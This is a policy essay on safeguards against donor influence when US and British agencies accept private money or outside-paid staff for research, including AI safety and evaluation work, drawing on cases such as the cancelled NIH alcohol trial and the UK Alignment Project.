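An internal investigation found that NIH staff and outside researchers sought the alcohol industry's money and biased the grant review towards particular scientists, Scientific American reported. To win the companies over, government scientists told executives that the trial could produce evidence strong enough to justify recommending alcohol in a healthy diet, according to *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”*. Senior staff also exchanged frequent emails with industry representatives and the trial's future leader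 before the foundation became involved and before NIH published its call for proposals, MDedge reports.

The trial had an intermediary, a public call and expert review, but these safeguards did little good because staff, donors and the favoured researcher had already settled much of the plan. NIH rules already prohibited staff from soliciting gifts, so a record of early contacts that someone outside the institute could have checked would have been more useful than another ban.

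The main change was the cancellation, after NIH and the donors had spent $15.8 million. The investigators also recommended a wider inquiry into how to stop staff from seeking outside money. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history of the affair, quotes NIH's director, Francis Collins: "So many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked."

The CDC's foundation has had a related problem with earmarked gifts. In 2015 the journalist Jeanne Lenzer reported in the BMJ that the drug company Genentech had given the foundation $600,000 for the CDC's work on testing and treating viral hepatitis. Genentech and its parent company sold hepatitis C tests and drugs, so the donor had chosen a subject from which it could profit, even though the money passed through a charity.

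One requirement worth copying from the law behind the NIH foundation is that the foundation must report the source and amount of its gifts of money each year, along with any restrictions on their use.

### Agreements that the public can read

An agency could publish a written agreement for every partnership on the day it starts, setting out what each side is paying, who proposed the subject, what the funder may see and how either side can leave. Given the alcohol trial, it should also list the earlier meetings between officials, the donor and any likely grantee. This would fill the largest gap in the public record of NSF's AI programmes.

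The closest thing to a federal manual is a guide to the legal issues from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small agency that advises others on procedure. According to *Project on Public-Private Partnerships* (Rubin and Raso, 2018), the project began with a 2015 meeting of agencies and private foundations. Two years later, ACUS brought together dozens of officials from 19 agencies, who helped write the guide.

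ACUS's *Public-Private Partnerships* (2018) is of limited use for AI research. It covers health, labour, education and diplomacy but leaves out research and development, so NSF's programmes fall outside its scope. ACUS also lets each agency decide which of its relationships count as partnerships, so an agency could avoid the advice by calling a partnership something else.

Publishing an agreement takes little more than staff time. Some donors would dislike having their meetings listed, and some officials might start phoning instead of writing. But even a false or incomplete list would give an inspector general a record to check.

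### Competition and distance from the funder

An agency can address favouritism among applicants by holding an open competition with outside reviewers, as NSF did in both of its AI programmes. NIST appears to have considered this for its safety research only after members of Congress objected to its plans.

Competitions are slow, which is a serious drawback when a company may release a dangerous model within weeks. An agency could skip the competition for urgent work and publish its reasons afterwards. Finding neutral judges is a harder problem, because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the money for AI safety research that many qualified reviewers will have received some of it or will hope to. The agency could ask reviewers to declare their funders, and it could limit each donor's grantees to no more than half of the panel.

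A related rule keeps the funder from choosing projects or seeing drafts. NSF kept Open Philanthropy from choosing projects but let it read the proposals and reviews. Under a stricter rule, the donor would see only the awards and the finished research. It would lose an easy way to learn about the field, so it might give less.

The ban on showing drafts to donors stops them from softening a think tank's findings before publication. It also stops them from correcting mistakes, though the think tank could accept factual corrections in writing and publish them with the report. No such rule can stop researchers from guessing what a donor would like to hear, but longer grants help because researchers have to ask for renewal less often.

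### Britain's Alignment Project

The British government has combined several of these safeguards. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million to fund research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, British public research agencies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million.

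OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million and the institute announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and said its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the institute to fund more of the projects it had already vetted.

Pooling the money makes the programme less dependent on any one backer. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total, so the programme could continue if OpenAI left. Because several backers are public bodies and the British institute has a large budget of its own, the institute can refuse a donor's demands more easily than CAISI could.

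A pool does not remove conflicts of interest, however. The institute tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies pay into its research fund. METR, the American evaluator, refuses company money for this reason. A pool also does not guarantee a range of opinion. Everyone who pays into the Alignment Project presumably considers alignment important, and a pool of ten foundations that care mainly about discrimination would be just as uniform.

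Pooled funds also make money harder to trace, as in NSF's programme on responsible technology. Requiring every member to disclose its contribution would solve this and keep the benefits of pooling.

### Partners who disagree

Partners with opposing interests can keep each other in check. The best-known American example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry set it up in 1980 and split its core costs equally. When industry groups and members of Congress challenged two studies that linked fine particles to early death, the institute arranged an independent reanalysis, which largely confirmed the original results in 2000. Car makers could hardly attribute that finding to the regulator's influence, because they funded the institute too.

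A jointly funded AI project might study how to test models for dangerous capabilities, with money from Coefficient Giving as well as a conservative foundation, a union federation and a company that opposes strict rules. Each funder would have a reason to look for errors that the others might overlook. Writing about political donations, Leicht similarly argues that a cause is easier to attack when only a few like-minded organisations represent it.

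Such a group would take longer to agree. It would probably do best with narrow technical questions, such as whether a test gives the same result twice, and worst with deciding which risks deserve funding. Officials would also have to decide which disagreements matter, because a panel balanced between Republicans and Democrats would still lack a balance of worldviews if every member worried about extinction.

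### Fellows and a public register

An agency could treat a fellow's main funder as if it were a former employer under federal ethics rules. Executive branch employees generally have to step aside from a matter when a recent former employer is a party to it and a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. This would be narrower than the complete ban Tim Stretton proposed on fellows working on their funder's issues, which would leave Horizon's AI fellows with little to do.

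The ethics rules concern matters with specific parties, so they would keep a fellow paid with Coefficient Giving's money away from, for example, an agreement between the agency and Coefficient Giving, but not from a licensing bill or a general safety rule. To cover those, the host office would need to write its own list of excluded subjects before the fellow starts. In a Senate office with only one AI expert, even a short list could remove expertise the office needs, so the office might let the fellow answer factual questions about an excluded bill while someone else writes the text.

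NSF has long used a simpler form of recusal. It borrows many scientists from universities, under the same 1970 law that covers some outside fellows, and keeps them away from proposals from their own university. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NSF develop a strategy for using these temporary staff and evaluate the results. Offices that take Horizon fellows could benefit from doing the same, because nobody has measured what the fellows change.

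Recusal also depends on knowing who the funder is. A public register could list everyone who works in Congress or an executive agency on an outside salary, with their dates, duties, employer and the original source of the money. This would add the original source to what the Senate already collects and extend the reporting requirement to the House. Britain's House of Commons publishes a register in which MPs' staff must declare other relevant paid work and gifts.

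The register would take away some privacy. A high threshold would protect small donors, but fellows would be more exposed. It would be easy to find everyone with a tie like the one that reportedly led to Collin Burns losing his job at CAISI, and some good candidates would stay away. This is a reason to pair the register with clear rules on recusal, so that an office can show how it handled a tie instead of dismissing the person.

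### The proposed NIST foundation

Congress could create a foundation to support NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would establish a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement) to help NIST work with the private sector, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the bill, compares the foundation to those at NIH, the CDC and the departments of Agriculture and Energy.

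The EPIC Act's Senate sponsors are two Democrats and two Republicans. Coons, Young and colleagues argue in *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* that tight budgets have delayed standards and made NIST miss chances to work with outsiders. The bill has made little progress. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) lists four Republican and three Democratic House co-sponsors, but no House action after the bill was introduced there on 1 April 2025.

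A foundation would give donors an orderly way to support AI testing while CAISI has little money. But the Commerce Department can already accept gifts, and the alcohol trial shows that an intermediary offers little protection when staff and donors deal with each other directly. Congress could improve on earlier foundations by requiring this one to name its donors, log contacts with NIST staff and reject gifts from companies whose models CAISI tests. The sponsors might find the last condition unacceptable because it would exclude some of the richest potential donors.

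### Public money instead of private

The government could avoid many of these problems by funding the work itself. NIH chose to do this in April 2018, when it dropped a plan to take drug companies' money for research on pain and opioid addiction. Its ethics advisers had warned that the companies' involvement could damage the research's credibility. NIH could afford to refuse the money because Congress had just given it a large funding increase for opioid research.

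CAISI is in a weaker position because the bill to write it into law would authorize spending of $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 but would not provide the money. At the committee vote in June, Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over it to hold up the bill.

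The version drafted for the House Science Committee, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would ease the hiring problem a little by letting the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, with their pay capped at a level tied to the vice president's salary. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too. The centre would have no power to regulate, and the law creating it would expire after five years.

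The draft does much less about influence. It does not mention donors or gifts, and it mentions fellowships only in a yearly report on staffing needs. The director would have to consult AI developers, but not the public, before publishing any standards. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so the administration could still keep them from the public. The director would have no fixed term, and a future White House could remove a director as quickly as Burns was removed.

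The bill has broad support but may run out of time. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. In mid-September Obernolte said that it and related bills could be combined into a single package for a House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). None had reached the House floor by then, and no record of a later vote is readily available. A bipartisan group of senators introduced *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in February, and it was sent to the Commerce Committee. BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) describes another bill, from April, that would also establish the centre in law.

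All of these bills, and the EPIC Act, will lapse in January unless they pass first. The new Democratic majority may want different terms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's partner on AI legislation, is rewriting their separate bill on the most powerful models and may proceed without him.

Appropriators will decide how much federal money is available, whichever bill passes. In May, the House proposal for 2027 would have given NIST around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The same proposal would cut NSF by a fifth. Cuts of that size give an agency a strong reason to look for donors.

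Replacing the fellows would be fairly cheap. At Horizon's current rates, an ordinary fellow's salary, benefits and allowances come to about $153,000 a year, so Congress could fund a hundred of them for roughly $15 million a year, plus training and administration. Replacing private research grants would cost far more. But the committee did approve another Obernolte bill, which would make permanent a pilot programme that gives academic researchers computing power and data, so that they depend less on donors and companies to study advanced AI.

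Public funding would still leave the work exposed to politics, because influence would move from donors to elected officials and their appointees, who are easier to vote out but can also stop research they dislike. A mixture of public and private funding is safer. Taxpayers could fund the work that government needs, such as testing models before release, and donors could fund additional research that would be useful to an agency but not essential.

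### What the First Amendment allows

Some critics would prefer to exclude funders whose politics they dislike. The Constitution limits officials' power to do this, and the limits depend on whether the officials are spending money, threatening someone or asking for advice.

Congress had required groups that took federal funds to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, as applied to the American groups that had sued, by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government can decide what its money pays for, but cannot use that money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the government should be free to choose partners who believe in its goals.

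Under this ruling, CAISI could fund research on cybersecurity but not on bias, if it chose, but it could not require an American contractor to renounce effective altruism or declare that AI will never threaten humanity. A 2020 ruling in the same dispute held that foreign organisations working abroad have no such protection, even if they are affiliated with American ones. A British institute would therefore have a weaker claim than an American think tank.

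In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like but may not use their power over a third party to punish it for its views.

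The Department of War was therefore free to post a slogan against effective altruism. A regulator who tried to punish a foundation for its opinions by telling banks to close its accounts or face an examination would be in much the same position as Vullo.

Officials have much more freedom when they choose advisers. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), college teachers outside the union objected that the state consulted only the union's representatives on certain policies. The Court held that people have a right to speak but no constitutional right to make officials listen. Presidents must choose whom to consult, and courts could hardly supervise every invitation. This freedom allowed Kamala Harris to appear with ten friendly foundations and Donald Trump to consult six technology companies.

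The government has less of that freedom once it has a contract with someone. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish collector who had criticised county officials, the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. The White House can stop inviting RAND's researchers to meetings, but cancelling RAND's contracts because of the researchers' opinions would expose it to a lawsuit. The law also requires formal advisory committees to be balanced.

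The safeguards are easiest to defend in court when they apply to every funder. An agency can cap the share of a programme that any one donor funds, or require every donor to publish its agreements. A rule aimed only at "left-wing" or "effective altruist" money would be open to challenge, and officials would have to decide which funders fit the label.

### The 2023 pledge under these rules

Most of the safeguards suit programmes in which the government receives outside money or staff. The ten-foundation commitment of 2023 gave the government neither, so several of the safeguards would have had no effect on it.

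| Safeguard | Effect on the 2023 commitment |
|---|---|
| Published agreement | The public could have seen how much of the $200 million was new and which grants counted |
| Open competition | Groups unknown to the foundations could have applied |
| No funder role in selection | The foundations would probably have refused, since the money was theirs |
| Pooled fund | One list of grants to check instead of ten |
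| Recusal of fellows | None |
| Register of outside-paid staff | None |
| Partners of differing views | Conservative and catastrophic-risk funders among the partners, and probably a narrower set of aims |
| Public money | Congress would have had to find $200 million, twenty times CAISI's yearly appropriation |

A published agreement would have achieved the most for the least effort. The vice president's office could have made its endorsement conditional on each foundation providing a short document that stated the amount, how much of it was new money, and which grants had already been made. Heising-Simons, for example, would have had to report that it was taking part through an existing fund. The White House might then have announced a smaller sum, but people could have checked it.

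Inviting other funders would have done more to answer the charge of political bias. If a conservative foundation had declined, there would still have been a record of the invitation. If some had accepted, the aims on racial bias and labour's priorities would have been harder to keep, but those on protecting elections and improving public services might have survived. Ford and its partners could still have funded any aims that were dropped, without the vice president's endorsement.

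The foundations had promised a review for 2024. If they had been required to publish the results by a fixed date, the review could have appeared before the election, while the officials who had endorsed the pledge were still in office to answer questions about it.
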